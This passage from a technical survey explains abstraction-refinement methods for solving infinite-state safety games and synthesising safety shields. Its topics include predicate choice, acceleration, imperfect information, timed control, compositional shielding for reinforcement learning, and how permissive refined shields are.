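The three-valued algorithm starts with the initial state, the bad state and a group G of all other states. It cannot prove G winning because G contains (1, 1), and it cannot prove G losing because G contains states like (0, 1). The initial state leads into G, so it is undetermined as well. The algorithm splits (1, 1) off from G and proves it losing in the next round. Then (1, 2) leads to a losing group, so the algorithm splits (1, 2) off too. After n splits, G still contains every (0, x) with x at least 1 and every (1, x) with x greater than n. G always contains a state that leads to a losing group, so the algorithm keeps splitting and never proves the initial state winning or losing.

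The counterexample-guided loop makes the same splits. The environment's first abstract counterstrategy goes from the initial state to G and then to the bad state. Focus keeps only (1, 1) in G and nothing at the root, because the initial state leads to (0, 1), so the counterstrategy is spurious. Shatter then separates (1, 1) from the rest of G. The next counterstrategy is one step longer, passing through (1, 1), and the loop separates (1, 2).

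The predicate "b = 0" ends this at once by splitting G into the states with b = 0 and those with b = 1. The initial state leads into the states with b = 0, and play never leaves them, so all of these states, including the initial one, are proven winning without another split. A finite region algebra guarantees that refinement ends, but refinement can also end without one if it finds the right predicates.

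The half with b = 1 remains undetermined, because the abstraction that favours the controller allows x to fall forever without reaching 0. This does not matter if the program only has to decide the initial state. A refinement loop for a shield runs until no group is undetermined, so it would keep splitting off (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on, even though it had already found every winning state.

Both loops miss the predicate "b = 1" because they split along the exact sets they compute. The set containing only (1, 1) is described by "b = 1 and x = 1". A program that adds these two conditions as separate predicates gets "b = 1" in its first refinement. Walker and Ryzhyk's kind of predicate abstraction would start with "b = 1", because it appears in the description of the bad state.

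### Trying simple predicates first

Interpolation may or may not find the right predicate. After one step, the play is at (0, 1), but the environment needs it to be at (1, 1). The interpolant "b ≤ 0" separates these states and settles the game. The interpolant "b + x ≤ 1" also separates them, but it only isolates (0, 1) from the rest of G. The solver must next separate (0, 2) from (1, 1) and may return "x ≥ 2", and if it keeps returning such formulas, refinement never ends.

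Dimitrova and Finkbeiner avoid this by restricting which interpolants the solver can return, a technique they take from software verification. Each inequality in an interpolant may only compare one variable with a whole number between −m and m. If no such interpolant exists, the loop increases m and tries again. For a given m there are finitely many such inequalities, so the loop can add only finitely many without increasing m. In the (b, x) game with m = 0, the solver can compare b and x only with 0. Comparing x with 0 does not separate (0, 1) from (1, 1), so the solver has to return "b ≤ 0".

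The restriction does not help if the necessary predicate lies outside the language for every m. Suppose an integer x starts at 0, the environment adds or subtracts 2 in each round, and 1 is the only bad value. The controller wins because x stays even, but the necessary predicate, "x is even", is not a comparison with a constant. Inequalities with constants up to m leave all numbers above m in one group, both odd and even. In the abstract game, the environment can therefore move from 0 up into this group and back down through the odd numbers to 1. Increasing m only makes this path longer, so the refinement loop never ends.

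### Summarising infinitely many steps

Splitting off (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3) and so on repeats the same argument for each number, and acceleration replaces these repetitions with a single argument that covers all numbers. *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2023) applies acceleration to attractors, the sets of states from which a player can force the play into a target. In a safety game, the lost states are the environment's attractor to the bad states.

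An acceleration lemma consists of three formulas, called base, step and conclusion. Any sequence that starts in a state satisfying the conclusion and always follows the step eventually reaches a state satisfying the base. For an integer x, one such lemma has the base "x ≤ 42", the step "the new x is smaller than the old x" and the conclusion "true", because an integer that keeps falling eventually reaches 42 or below.

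For the states of the (b, x) game with b = 1, the base "x = 0" and the same step are enough, since x is a natural number. The environment's attractor contains (1, 0) from the start, and x falls in every round whatever the controller does, so the program can add all states with b = 1 at once. The next pass adds nothing, so the computation ends, and the remaining states, those with b = 0, are the winning set. The computation also proves that all other states are lost, which the predicate "b = 0" alone does not.

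A program may use a lemma only if the player can enforce its step. In an example by Heim and Dimitrova, the environment chooses an integer i in each round. If x is at most 42 or i is 0, the play moves to the goal. Otherwise the controller must either add i to x or subtract it. The ordinary computation finds that the controller wins if x ≤ 42, then if x ≤ 43, then if x ≤ 44, and never ends. But the controller can enforce the lemma's step, a decrease in x, by subtracting positive numbers and adding negative ones, so the lemma proves that it wins from every x.

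If i = 0 no longer leads to the goal, the environment can play 0 forever and x never changes. The lemma about falling integers is still true, but the controller can no longer force x to fall, so it wins only if x ≤ 42 at the start. When verifying a program without players, it can be enough to know what a loop does to x. In a game, the solver can apply the lemma only after solving a smaller game to determine whether a player can force the play to stay in the loop and make progress.

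Sometimes no single quantity falls in every round. In a game from Heim and Dimitrova's work on modular acceleration, the controller has to bring an integer y down to 0. It can lower y only if another integer x is at most 0 or the environment allows it, and the environment then chooses a new x. In all other rounds, the controller can lower only x. The proof combines two simple lemmas so that either y falls, or y stays the same and x falls. Modular acceleration builds such combinations out of simple lemmas, whereas the earlier method left the solver to find a complete lemma in one large search.

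The new method also reuses the proofs it finds. In a related game, the controller has to return to a location repeatedly while a counter c stays at −200 or above. The computation has to show that the controller can return with c ≥ −200, then with c ≥ −199, and so on up to c ≥ 0. The same proof works each time, so the method stores it once, with the target as a parameter, and for each later case only needs a quick check that it applies.

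The lemmas consist of linear inequalities, so they do not help in the game where x changes by 2. The environment can bring x down to 1 from any odd number above 1, but x skips 1 when it starts from an even number, and no linear inequality on x separates odd numbers from even ones.

### Arguments about loops that cannot last

Refinement loops can also learn such facts from a failed counterstrategy. In a test problem from Maderbacher and Bloem, the environment picks any integer x, and the controller must make it negative by raising or lowering it by 1 each round. The only initial predicate is "x < 0", so in the abstract game the environment can keep x non-negative forever. Ordinary refinement rules this out for x = 0, then for x = 1, and so on without end.

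In *LTL Synthesis on Infinite-State Arenas defined by Programs* (Azzopardi, Piterman and colleagues, 2023), if the counterstrategy fails while trying to repeat a loop, the tool writes the loop as a small program, here "while x ≥ 0, subtract 1 from x". A termination checker proves that this program ends and returns a ranking function, a quantity that falls on each pass and cannot fall forever. In this case the function is x. The tool then adds a fairness assumption to the abstract game: if x falls infinitely often, it must also rise or drop below 0 infinitely often. After this single refinement, the controller wins by always lowering x.

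The tool refines this way only when the counterstrategy fails in a loop, and otherwise adds predicates. In a safety game, the environment's abstract counterstrategy may have no loop, as in the (b, x) game, where it is a plain path. Fairness assumptions are therefore mainly useful when the controller has to make something happen, and whether refinement of a safety game ends still depends on the choice of predicates.

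Chatterjee and colleagues search for a decreasing quantity without using refinement. They study reachability games over real-valued variables with polynomial rules, in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to avoid it. Their ranking certificate is a function f that assigns a number to every state and is at least 0 at the initial state. From any non-target state where f is at least 0, every move of the avoiding player must lower f by at least 1 without making it negative, while the reaching player needs only one such move. Since f cannot fall forever, the reaching player can force the play to the target.

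If the target is the set of bad states, the environment is the reaching player, and a certificate proves that the controller loses. In the (b, x) game, the function that equals x where b = 1 and −1 where b = 0 proves that the controller loses from every state with b = 1.

Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm searches for polynomial certificates in sub-exponential time. It is semi-complete, meaning it finds a certificate if one of the required form exists. The previous method with comparable guarantees handled only linear rules and took double-exponential time.

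The algorithm was tested on the Cinderella-Stepmother game. In each round, the stepmother distributes one litre of water among five buckets in a circle, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. The stepmother wins if a bucket overflows. Mathematicians already knew that she can always win if each bucket's capacity is less than 2 litres. Earlier programs could confirm this for capacities up to 1.4 litres, then 1.7, and then 2 − 10⁻²⁰. The new algorithm proves it for every capacity below 2 litres.

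A certificate also limits the length of the play, because the initial value of f bounds how many times f can fall. The reaching player wins some games that have no such limit. Suppose the avoiding player first chooses any number x, and x then falls by 1 in each round until it is negative. The play always reaches the target, but the avoiding player can make it arbitrarily long, so no certificate exists. Certificates prove only which states are lost, which is a more serious limitation for a shield. A shield needs to know where the controller can stay safe forever, and the search doesn't prove that.

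### Systems with continuous motion

All these methods assume that a program can compute the effect of a move exactly. This is usually impossible for hybrid systems, in which continuous quantities follow differential equations while a controller switches between modes. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, adapted the refinement loop to such systems, but only for the case with no opposing player. Their loop computes a set that contains every state the system can reach, and possibly some it cannot.

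Their example is a car that drives at speed 2 on a road next to a canal. The road extends 1 unit to either side of its middle, and the canal begins 2 units to the left of the middle. The car starts on the road, heading up to 45 degrees to either side. When it crosses the left edge of the road, the controller turns it to the right at 45 degrees per time unit. The question is whether the car can end up in the canal.

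The initial abstraction has eight groups, roughly one per mode, and ignores the motion. The first counterexample goes from the road to the left border and then into the canal. The car can reach the border, so the loop encloses the possible trajectories in polyhedra and separates the border states that the car can reach from the rest. It then looks for the trajectory from the reachable border states that comes closest to the canal. The distance is positive, so the loop deletes the step from these states to the canal from the abstraction and moves on to the next counterexample.

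The car turns on a circle with a radius of about 2.55, and at a heading of 45 degrees it goes about 0.75 beyond the edge of the road, which leaves 0.25 to the canal. If the computed set extended more than 0.25 too far, the loop could not rule out the counterexample, even though the car never reaches the canal.

If the loop reports that the system is safe, this is correct, because the enlarged set contains everything that can really happen. A surviving counterexample may still be spurious. To confirm it, the program has to follow it again using a set that contains only states the system can certainly reach. The danger is real if this set is not empty at the end. Otherwise, the question stays open. Clarke and colleagues argue that with tight approximations, an unresolved counterexample points to a very small safety margin, and that it may be better to redesign the system than to refine further.

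With an opposing player, Focus would have to run twice, once with enlarged sets of outcomes and once with reduced sets. The defeat is spurious if no state survives at the root in the first run, and real if some state survives there in the second. Otherwise, it could be either. Splitting the groups further does not help with a state whose margin of winning or losing is smaller than the approximation error, so such a state can remain undetermined however long the loop runs.

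Approximation can also stop a loop that would otherwise run forever. Clarke and colleagues show this with a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter. The question is whether the string MI can be turned into MU by repeatedly applying four rules: add a U after a final I, double everything after the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. A loop that computes the reachable strings exactly never ends.

Clarke and colleagues therefore keep only the number of I's modulo 3. Doubling the string doubles this remainder modulo 3, and the other rules leave it unchanged. The puzzle starts with remainder 1, so the remainder is always 1 or 2. MU has no I, so its remainder is 0. After one refinement there are three groups, one for each remainder, and the model checker confirms that MU is unreachable. The approximation allows many steps that the rules forbid, but it discards the details that kept the exact loop refining.

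## Refinement when the controller cannot see the whole state

In most of the games so far, the controller knew the exact state. A real controller knows only what its sensors report, so it has to act the same way in all situations that look the same to it. An abstraction can now cause false defeats by taking away the controller's information as well as by taking away its moves.

A game with imperfect information is a safety game with an observation equivalence, which relates states the controller cannot tell apart. Equivalent states must offer the same actions. Two histories look the same if they have the same length and equivalent states at each position. The controller may use only consistent strategies, which prescribe the same action after any two histories that look the same.

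Suppose the nine-level tank has no gauge, and the controller knows only that it starts at level 5. After "open" the level is 6 or 7, and after a following "closed" it is 4, 5 or 6. Each round adds one possible level. After nine rounds there are ten possible levels and only nine are safe, so the controller loses a game that it would win with a gauge. A single lamp that lights when the level is above 4 is enough for the controller to win, by opening the valve when the lamp is off and closing it when the lamp is on.

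### Playing on sets of possible states

John Reif showed in 1984 how to turn such a game into one with perfect information. In this knowledge-based subset construction, each state of the new game is a set K of original states that look alike and that the controller considers possible. When the controller chooses an action, the construction collects every outcome of that action from the states in K. The environment then picks one of the observations these outcomes can produce, and the outcomes with that observation form the next set. A set is bad if it contains a bad state. In the tank with the lamp, closing the valve at K = {5, …, 9} can lead to levels 3 to 8. The next set is {3, 4} if the lamp is off and {5, …, 8} if it is on.

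The new game is an ordinary safety game, so all the earlier methods apply to it, but it can be exponentially larger. Nine levels that look alike have 511 non-empty subsets, and 40 such states have more than a trillion. Dimitrova (2013), in *Synthesis and Control of Infinite-State Systems with Partial Observability*, notes that this blow-up occurs when the game is given as an explicit state machine. If the whole problem is given as a linear temporal logic formula, hiding information does not raise the complexity, which is doubly exponential either way.

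A controller that can win from a set K of possible states can also win from any subset of K, since it then knows more, so an algorithm needs to store only the largest winning sets. Such algorithms can even handle some infinite games, but someone has to choose the observations in advance.

### A false defeat caused by missing information

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner illustrate the new difficulty with a value h, either 0 or 1, that is hidden from the controller. The controller must answer with the value of h. It can see a number x that changes over time. If h is 0, x is always positive or always negative, and if h is 1, x flips its sign. After seeing x twice, the controller can work out h.

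An abstraction might start with predicates for h and for the controller's answer, since these define the bad states. It has no predicate for x, so the abstract controller cannot tell which value h has and loses whatever it answers. Every move in the abstract game is also possible in the real one, since the environment can choose either value of h and the controller can give either answer, so the defeat is false only because the abstract controller knows less than the real one.

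Focus, the check for games with perfect information, does not work here. Suppose the controller never sees x. It then has to guess h, so it has no winning strategy and the defeat is real. But Focus looks for a single state in which the environment can beat both answers. No such state exists, because the answer equal to h is always correct, so Focus would wrongly classify the defeat as spurious.

The guessing game is also not determined, meaning that neither player has a strategy that guarantees a win. The controller may answer wrongly, but each value the environment could hide has a right answer. A counterexample therefore has to allow a different hidden value for each answer, as long as the controller would have observed the same things before answering.

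### The refinement loop

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner abstract the game before building the subsets. The subsets therefore range over a few groups of states instead of all concrete states, which matters because the concrete game may be infinite. Each abstract state is a set of groups that agree on all visible predicates, which are those containing only visible variables. As before, the abstraction favours the environment, so if the controller wins the abstract game, it has a consistent winning strategy in the original.

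If the environment wins the abstract game, the loop tests the environment's counterstrategy with a strategy-tree formula, which Fu and colleagues later adopted for their robots. This formula combines one trace formula for each sequence of controller actions, and the counterstrategy is genuine exactly if all the trace formulas can be true together.

The choice of which variables the trace formulas share encodes what the controller knows. Two trace formulas share their visible variables until their action sequences first differ, because the controller must have seen the same things up to then. Each formula has its own copies of the hidden variables from the start.

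In the game with h and x, the controller sees two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The answer 0 fails if h = 1, which requires x₁ and x₂ to have different signs. The answer 1 fails if h = 0, which requires them to have the same sign. Each condition is satisfiable alone, but both formulas contain the same x₁ and x₂, so they contradict each other and the defeat is spurious. Without x, the joint formula requires only that one copy of h is 1 and the other is 0, which is satisfiable, so the controller really loses.

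A spurious defeat leads to one of two refinements:

- If a single trace formula is unsatisfiable, the abstract moves are too imprecise. For example, the abstract environment might answer "open" with an overflow although the tank starts at level 5. The loop goes backwards through the tree, much as Focus does but for one action sequence at a time, and computes the states from which the bad outcome is possible. The predicates that describe these states, here "level at least 8", refine the abstract moves.
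- If every trace formula is satisfiable but the joint formula is not, the abstract controller sees too little. The loop looks for a group of trace formulas that can be true together and another trace formula that contradicts them. It computes an interpolant of the two sides and adds the predicates in it, which the controller can observe.

After the loop adds observations, the environment may still win with a more precise version of the same counterstrategy. If so, the loop also refines the moves that this version uses. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner prove that after each round, neither the old counterstrategy nor any refined version of it can win.

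In the example, the loop adds the predicate "x > 0", so the abstract controller can rule out h = 1 if x is positive twice. The predicate is useful because it lets the controller remember something about the past. It does not separate winning states from losing ones, because the controller wins with either sign of x, so a method that splits groups only where the future of the play differs would not add it.

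### Interpolants about one moment and visible variables only

A new predicate should not mix hidden and visible variables. Suppose v is visible and h is hidden. If the abstraction contains only the predicate "v ≥ h", the abstract controller cannot see whether it is true and learns nothing about v, although the real controller knows v exactly. Interpolants avoid this problem because they contain only variables that the trace formulas share, and those are all visible.

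A predicate must also describe a single state, and ordinary interpolation does not ensure this. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the values of x at two different moments, and one side requires x₁ ≥ 3 and x₂ ≥ 4 while the other requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5. A standard solver may add the first two inequalities and return x₁ + x₂ ≥ 7. This is a correct interpolant, but it cannot define groups of states because it relates values from two moments.

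Dimitrova and Finkbeiner's interpolation algorithm, LILA, receives the variables sorted by time point. Like the standard method, it searches for a sum of inequalities that produces the contradiction, but it also requires the sum to split into parts that each use variables from only one time point. Here the parts are "x₁ ≥ 3" and "x₂ ≥ 4", and LILA returns their conjunction. The loop then drops the time indices to get the predicates "x ≥ 3" and "x ≥ 4".

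For two sets of linear inequalities, LILA finds an interpolant of this form whenever one exists, but sometimes none exists. For example, if x rises by 1 in one set and falls by 1 in the other, only a comparison between x₁ and x₂ separates the sets, and no finite list of conditions that each involve a single moment can replace it.

The termination theorem requires a finite region algebra, as for games with perfect information. It also requires the visible sets in the algebra to be those the solver can describe by comparing visible variables with integers between −m and m, for some m. If two plays that end in bad states look different to the controller at some point, one of these visible sets must separate them at that point or earlier.

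This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The game with h and x does not meet it if x can be any fraction, because x may be 1.25 throughout one losing play and 1.5 throughout another, and no comparison with a whole number separates the two plays. The loop can still finish on this game after adding "x > 0".

### Choosing when to look and when to act

The loop assumes that the controller has finitely many actions. A controller with a clock has infinitely many, because it can act at any moment. Timed control with imperfect information is undecidable in general, so earlier methods fixed a time grid, such as whole or half seconds, and tried finer grids if the controller lost. *Counterexample-guided Synthesis of Observation Predicates* (Dimitrova and Finkbeiner, 2012) instead uses refinement to find the relevant moments.

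In one example, a controller must fire the right piston for each type of box to push it off a conveyor belt, but it sees only a sensor and its own clock. The sensor detects boxes of type 1 between 4 and 6 seconds after the start and boxes of type 2 between 7 and 8 seconds. Both types reach their piston after 9 to 10 seconds and stay there until at least second 11.

Whole seconds are too coarse because at second 10 the box may still be on its way, and at second 11 it may have passed. The controller can win by firing at 10.5 seconds and choosing the piston according to whether the sensor responded before second 7. The time 10.5 is an action point, a moment at which the controller can act. The condition "the clock shows at least 7" is a decision predicate, which helps the controller choose an action.

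The method starts without action points and lets the environment decide when a delayed action takes place, up to the next action point. This leaves the controller with finitely many choices, so the earlier loop can add decision predicates. If the environment still wins, the solver checks whether the environment could counter every waiting time the controller might choose. If not, the solver looks for waiting times that defeat the environment and adds them as action points. It tries one constant per decision, then two, and so on. This search is not guaranteed to end.

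Dimitrova and Finkbeiner tested a prototype on two production-line problems, box painting and brick sorting. They added the same large number to all positive time constants to make a fine time grid necessary. They compared the prototype with UPPAAL-TIGA, a solver for timed games, and gave UPPAAL-TIGA a fixed time grid on which the controller could win.

| Added to the constants | Painting, refinement (s) | Painting, UPPAAL-TIGA (s) | Bricks, refinement (s) | Bricks, UPPAAL-TIGA (s) |
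|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5 | 0.08 | 24.9 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 29.7 | 3.6 | 25.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 29.5 | 336 | 25.3 | 302 |
| 10,000 | 54.9 | over 1,800 | 25.8 | over 1,800 |
| 100,000 | 52.9 | over 1,800 | 25.4 | over 1,800 |

Refinement needed two action points for painting and three for bricks regardless of the constants, so its running time hardly depends on them, while a solver with a fixed grid has to count through all the units. With small constants, refinement was hundreds of times slower than the fixed-grid solver. The sample is also only two problems, both of which can be won with very few action points.

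### Choosing sensors

Refinement can also help a designer choose sensors. If a robot loses with its current sensors, Fu and colleagues rerun the loop as if every variable were visible. If the robot still loses, no sensor will help. If it wins, the predicates in the final abstraction identify what it needs to observe, and the constants in them show how precise the measurements must be.

For the robot that learns one coordinate only every other step, all constants in the predicates had at most one decimal place, as in "y ≥ 2.5", so a sensor with that precision is enough. No predicate used the vertical position of one of the two obstacles, so the robot does not need to measure it. In a harder version, the robot also could not see one of the obstacles, and which one depended on the room it was in. The loop took 21 rounds and about 30 minutes, and ended with 60 predicates and 8,855 abstract states.

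The robot won both versions with its limited sensors, so these experiments show how to read the required precision from the predicates but do not test repairing a sensor set that is too weak. The resulting list is sufficient but may not be minimal, because a different refinement run might have found a strategy that needs fewer measurements.

### Replacing imperfect information with perfect information

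*An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) avoids the subset construction. It studies whether a team of agents can achieve a goal when each agent sees only part of the state and remembers everything it has seen. This problem is undecidable in general, even for finite systems.

The abstraction merges states that at least one team member cannot tell apart. If one agent confuses s with t and another confuses t with u, all three states belong to the same group. The abstract team then has perfect information about the current group, and there are never more groups than states. As in three-valued games, the abstraction uses may and must transitions, so a property can be true, false or undefined. A true or false result also holds in the original system. If the result is undefined, the method looks for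 a state responsible for this and refines the abstraction there.

In one example, two trains and a signal controller choose directions at a junction. Train 1 and the signal controller can agree on "left" and complete the agreement before the system returns to its start. But the first abstraction merges two states in which they have agreed on "left" with two in which they have agreed on "right", so this property is undefined there.

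Dimitrova and Finkbeiner's method represents the limits on the controller's knowledge exactly enough to decide the game, but this can make the number of subsets grow exponentially. Its loop always reaches an answer if their termination condition is met, but it handles only safety goals and a single controller. Belardinelli and colleagues' method handles teams and a much wider range of goals, and it can check each abstraction in polynomial time for the simpler goals. However, its loop may never find a definite answer.

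### Shields that act on beliefs

A shield for a controller with limited sensors has to identify the actions that are safe in every state that is still possible. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build such shields for partially observable Markov decision processes, models in which outcomes are random and the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state directly. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over states, and the belief support, the set of states with positive probability, is the set K of the subset construction.

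The shield consists of a table that lists the permitted actions for each belief support and a state estimator that updates the support after every action and observation. The shield permits an action only if every support that can follow is also winning. For example, in a grid world called Evade, where an agent has to escape a faster robot, the shield blocks moves towards places where the robot might be. The agent can scan the grid, which shrinks the support and makes more moves safe.

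Building the shield requires only a list of the transitions that can occur, not their probabilities. If the list contains extra transitions, a shield that only has to avoid bad states remains correct. A shield that must also preserve a route to a target needs the exact list, because the only apparent route might depend on a transition that cannot occur.

Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six grid worlds with 37 to 5,976 states. Computing a shield took between 2 seconds and 3 minutes. The table gives the average number of safety violations for one learning algorithm, which trained for 5,000 episodes with at most one violation in each.

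| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the construction of the shield. The low numbers for the gradual switch-off show that the agents learned most of the safe behaviour themselves. Agents that received the belief support but no shield still made unsafe choices.

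Shielded agents also usually learned faster, because their episodes did not end in early crashes. In Evade the benefit was small because the shield often blocked nothing, and the collisions it did prevent were unlikely. In an environment where a rover must not run out of fuel, the unshielded agent did better when episodes were very short. It risked running out and often arrived in time, while the shield sent the rover back to recharge.

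Belief supports limit the size of the models this method can handle. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Each part also includes the states reachable from it in one step, which are treated as final. The agent may take an action only if all the local shields permit it.

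For a maze with 101 states, the compositional method reduced the computation from 598 to 55 seconds, but for the smallest maze it took 2 seconds instead of 1. It also solved a pursuit problem with 49,235 states, on which the single shield timed out. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu describe the gain in model size as two orders of magnitude, but the largest model that the single shield could handle had 10,368 states, so the gain is about fivefold among the models whose full size they report. Agents with local shields never violated safety, and after training they reached the goal in 95 percent of runs, as often as agents with a single shield. During training they reached it in 75 percent of runs, compared with 90 percent for a single shield.

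The safety theorem for local shields guarantees that no permitted action leads to a bad state, but not that some action will always be permitted. Suppose the car from the earlier example approaches the wall, one part covers distances of 3 or more, and the other covers distances 0 to 2. From distance 5 at speed 3, the first shield lets the driver keep that speed, because the next state, distance 2 at speed 3, is not bad and counts as final. But a crash is unavoidable from there, so the second shield blocks every action. Overlapping parts can prevent this. If the second part also covers distance 5, its shield forbids keeping speed 3 there.

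Neither method uses a refinement loop. Both compute their shields by satisfiability solving on finite models with fixed observations, and their belief supports contain concrete states rather than groups of states. In the compositional method, people choose the parts to match each problem's layout. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu suggest automating this by cutting the transition graph where it has few connections. Such a cut would depend only on the model's structure, whereas a refinement loop would use failed shields to decide where to change the parts.

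## How much freedom refinement gives back

A refinement loop usually stops once it has determined who wins from the initial states. A shield should also cover every other winning state, because the agent may visit any of them, and allow every safe action in each winning state. State coverage is the share of truly winning states in which a shield allows at least one action. Action permissiveness is the share of truly safe state-action pairs that it allows.

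The three goals differ in the example of the car that drives towards a wall. The new speed can be at most 1 away from the old one, and it is safe if the car can still stop in time. Speed 0 is always safe, speed 1 needs a distance of at least 1, speed 2 at least 3, and speed 3 at least 6. This gives 76 safe pairs of a state and a new speed across the 36 winning states.

Suppose plays start with the car at rest and there is one group for each of the four speeds. The three-valued algorithm again proves all states with speeds 0 and 1 winning without a split. These include all initial states, so a loop that only has to decide the game stops here, with 20 of the 36 winning states covered. Two splits remove the lost states from the other two groups and raise the coverage to 100 percent.

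Even then the shield may be useless. Suppose it allows an action only if the action is safe in every state of the group. The group for speed 0 contains distance 0, where driving off means a crash, so the shield forbids driving off at any distance. In the other groups it allows only braking. It therefore allows 36 of the 76 safe state-action pairs, one for each winning state, and the car stops and never moves again. The refinement loop cannot improve this because every group already has a definite verdict.

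### Nine of fourteen

The two-group tank has the same problem. If the nine levels are split after any level k from 2 to 7, only "open" is safe throughout the lower group and only "closed" is safe throughout the upper group. The lower group contributes k safe level-action pairs and the upper group contributes 9 − k. Every such split, including the one after level 4 that an interpolant can supply, therefore keeps 9 of the 14 safe pairs. State coverage is 100 percent, but action permissiveness is 64 percent.

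Shatter's three-way split allows all 14 pairs because all levels in a group have the same safe actions. In any safety game, the abstract game allows every safe action if no group mixes winning states with other states and all winning states in a group have the same safe actions. Each of these actions then leads from the whole group only to winning states. With k actions there are 2^k − 1 non-empty sets of safe actions, so one group for each set, one for lost but safe states and one for bad states are always enough.

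A full set of permissions can therefore require a much finer abstraction than the three groups that determine the verdicts. In the car game, four groups cover the winning states, but allowing every safe speed takes ten if states with different speeds must be in separate groups.

### Checking the outcomes of each action

A shield can also recover the lost actions without splitting any groups. In the current concrete state q, it computes the outcomes of each action a and allows a if they all lie in proven winning groups (T(q, a) ⊆ ∪M). Every allowed action leads to a state from which the controller can stay in ∪M, so the shield remains correct. It also allows every action that the group-wide rule allows.

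For the tank, the check allows exactly the 14 safe pairs, even with all nine levels in one group, because the three-valued algorithm proves that the group is winning. For the car, the check gives the following results if the shield acts only in proven winning states.

| Splits | Winning states covered | Safe pairs allowed by the group-wide rule | Safe pairs allowed by checking outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
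| 0 | 20 of 36 | 20 of 76 | 38 of 76 |
| 1 | 29 of 36 | 29 of 76 | 61 of 76 |
| 2 | 36 of 36 | 36 of 76 | 76 of 76 |

The check misses a safe action only if one of its outcomes is a winning state that the loop has not proved winning. Once the loop has proved every winning state, the check misses no safe actions.

The check takes more computation during operation than a group-wide shield, which looks up the current group in a table. It needs the exact current state, a model of how that state can change, and one test for every outcome of every action. In the tank, that is four tests, since each of the two valve settings has two outcomes. With continuous disturbances, an action has infinitely many outcomes, and the shield must enclose them in a computed set before it can test them. A robot with five forward speeds and 17 turning rates would need 85 such sets in every control step. The check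 also cannot be used by a controller whose only input is the lamp for levels above 4, since the lamp shows the group but not the level.

### Why a split never loses a proven state

If cpre is exact, splitting groups can enlarge the set of proven winning states but never shrink it. Let W₁ be the set of concrete states in the proven winning groups before a split. Every state in W₁ is safe and lies in cpre(W₁), so it has an action that keeps the play in W₁. After the split, W₁ is still a union of whole groups. The new fixed-point computation starts with all safe groups, including those in W₁, and removes a group only if some state in it has no action that keeps the play within the remaining groups. As long as all of W₁ remains, every state in W₁ has such an action, so the computation never removes a group in W₁.

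Refinement cannot reduce action permissiveness either, because an action whose outcomes all lay in W₁ still leads only to proven winning states, and an action that was safe throughout a group is safe throughout each of its parts.

This argument requires the new groups to be parts of the old ones. A different grouping can be worse even if it has more groups. With the groups {1, …, 4} and {5, …, 9}, the tank's controller wins the abstract game, but with {1}, {2, …, 8} and {9}, it loses everywhere. "Open" can overflow from level 8 and "closed" can run dry from level 2, so the middle group is lost, and the only safe move from either end leads into it. When engineers refine a grid by choosing a smaller cell width, the new cells are often not parts of the old ones. For example, cells of width 0.08 do not all fit inside cells of width 0.10.

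Approximate outcomes can also break the argument. Suppose a program computes the outcomes of "open" exactly for levels 1 to 4, but runs out of time on the smaller group {1, 2} and assumes that anything can happen there. The proof then fails for the smaller group. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) rules this out by explicitly assuming that the computed outcomes of a region lie within those of any region that contains it. Several common numerical methods meet this assumption, including the one in the paper's own tool.

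A program without such a method can keep the old proven states and their actions when it refines. If the controller can stay in W₁ and can also stay in W₂, it can stay in their union by using, from each state, the strategy for the set that contains that state. Keeping the old states is safe as long as the old proof was sound. A proof based on sampled outcomes may not be, and a finer grid can then correctly shrink the winning set because it reveals a dangerous outcome that the coarser grid missed.

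### What a grid can express

For vehicles, circuits and other continuous systems, engineers usually divide the state space into a grid of cells and solve the game on the cells with the group-wide rule. This is called abstraction-based control. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the resulting controller is safe, but the method may miss a controller that exists or cover fewer states than the best one. The controller is maximally permissive with respect to the abstraction, not the real system.

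The refined shield matches the most permissive shield for the original game only if the abstraction can express the winning set and the allowed actions. A grid often cannot. For example, a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so if speed and distance are real-valued, the edge of the winning set is a curve that no finite number of axis-aligned boxes can follow exactly. The shield therefore excludes a strip of safe states along the curve. Smaller cells make the strip thinner, but halving the cell width in every dimension multiplies the number of cells by 2^n for n state variables.

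Corsi and colleagues need permissive shields because they combine them while the robot is moving. The robot sees only a small square around itself and discovers obstacles as it goes. Before deployment, they compute one shield for each grid cell that might contain an obstacle. At runtime, the program takes the shields for the occupied cells and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. It then removes states with no remaining actions, along with any states that become losing as a result.

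The tank illustrates the method if one shield prevents overflow and another prevents running dry. The first allows "closed" at every level and "open" up to level 7. The second allows "open" at every level and "closed" from level 3 up. The pairs of level and action that both shields allow are exactly the 14 safe pairs. In the tank with three safe levels, the shields share no action at level 2. Removing level 2 leaves no actions at levels 1 and 3, so the program correctly finds that the controller loses.

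Combining the shields works because each one allows every action that is safe for its own rule. A shield that never opens the valve also prevents overflow, and one that never closes it also prevents running dry. Each of these is correct for its own rule, but together they allow no action.

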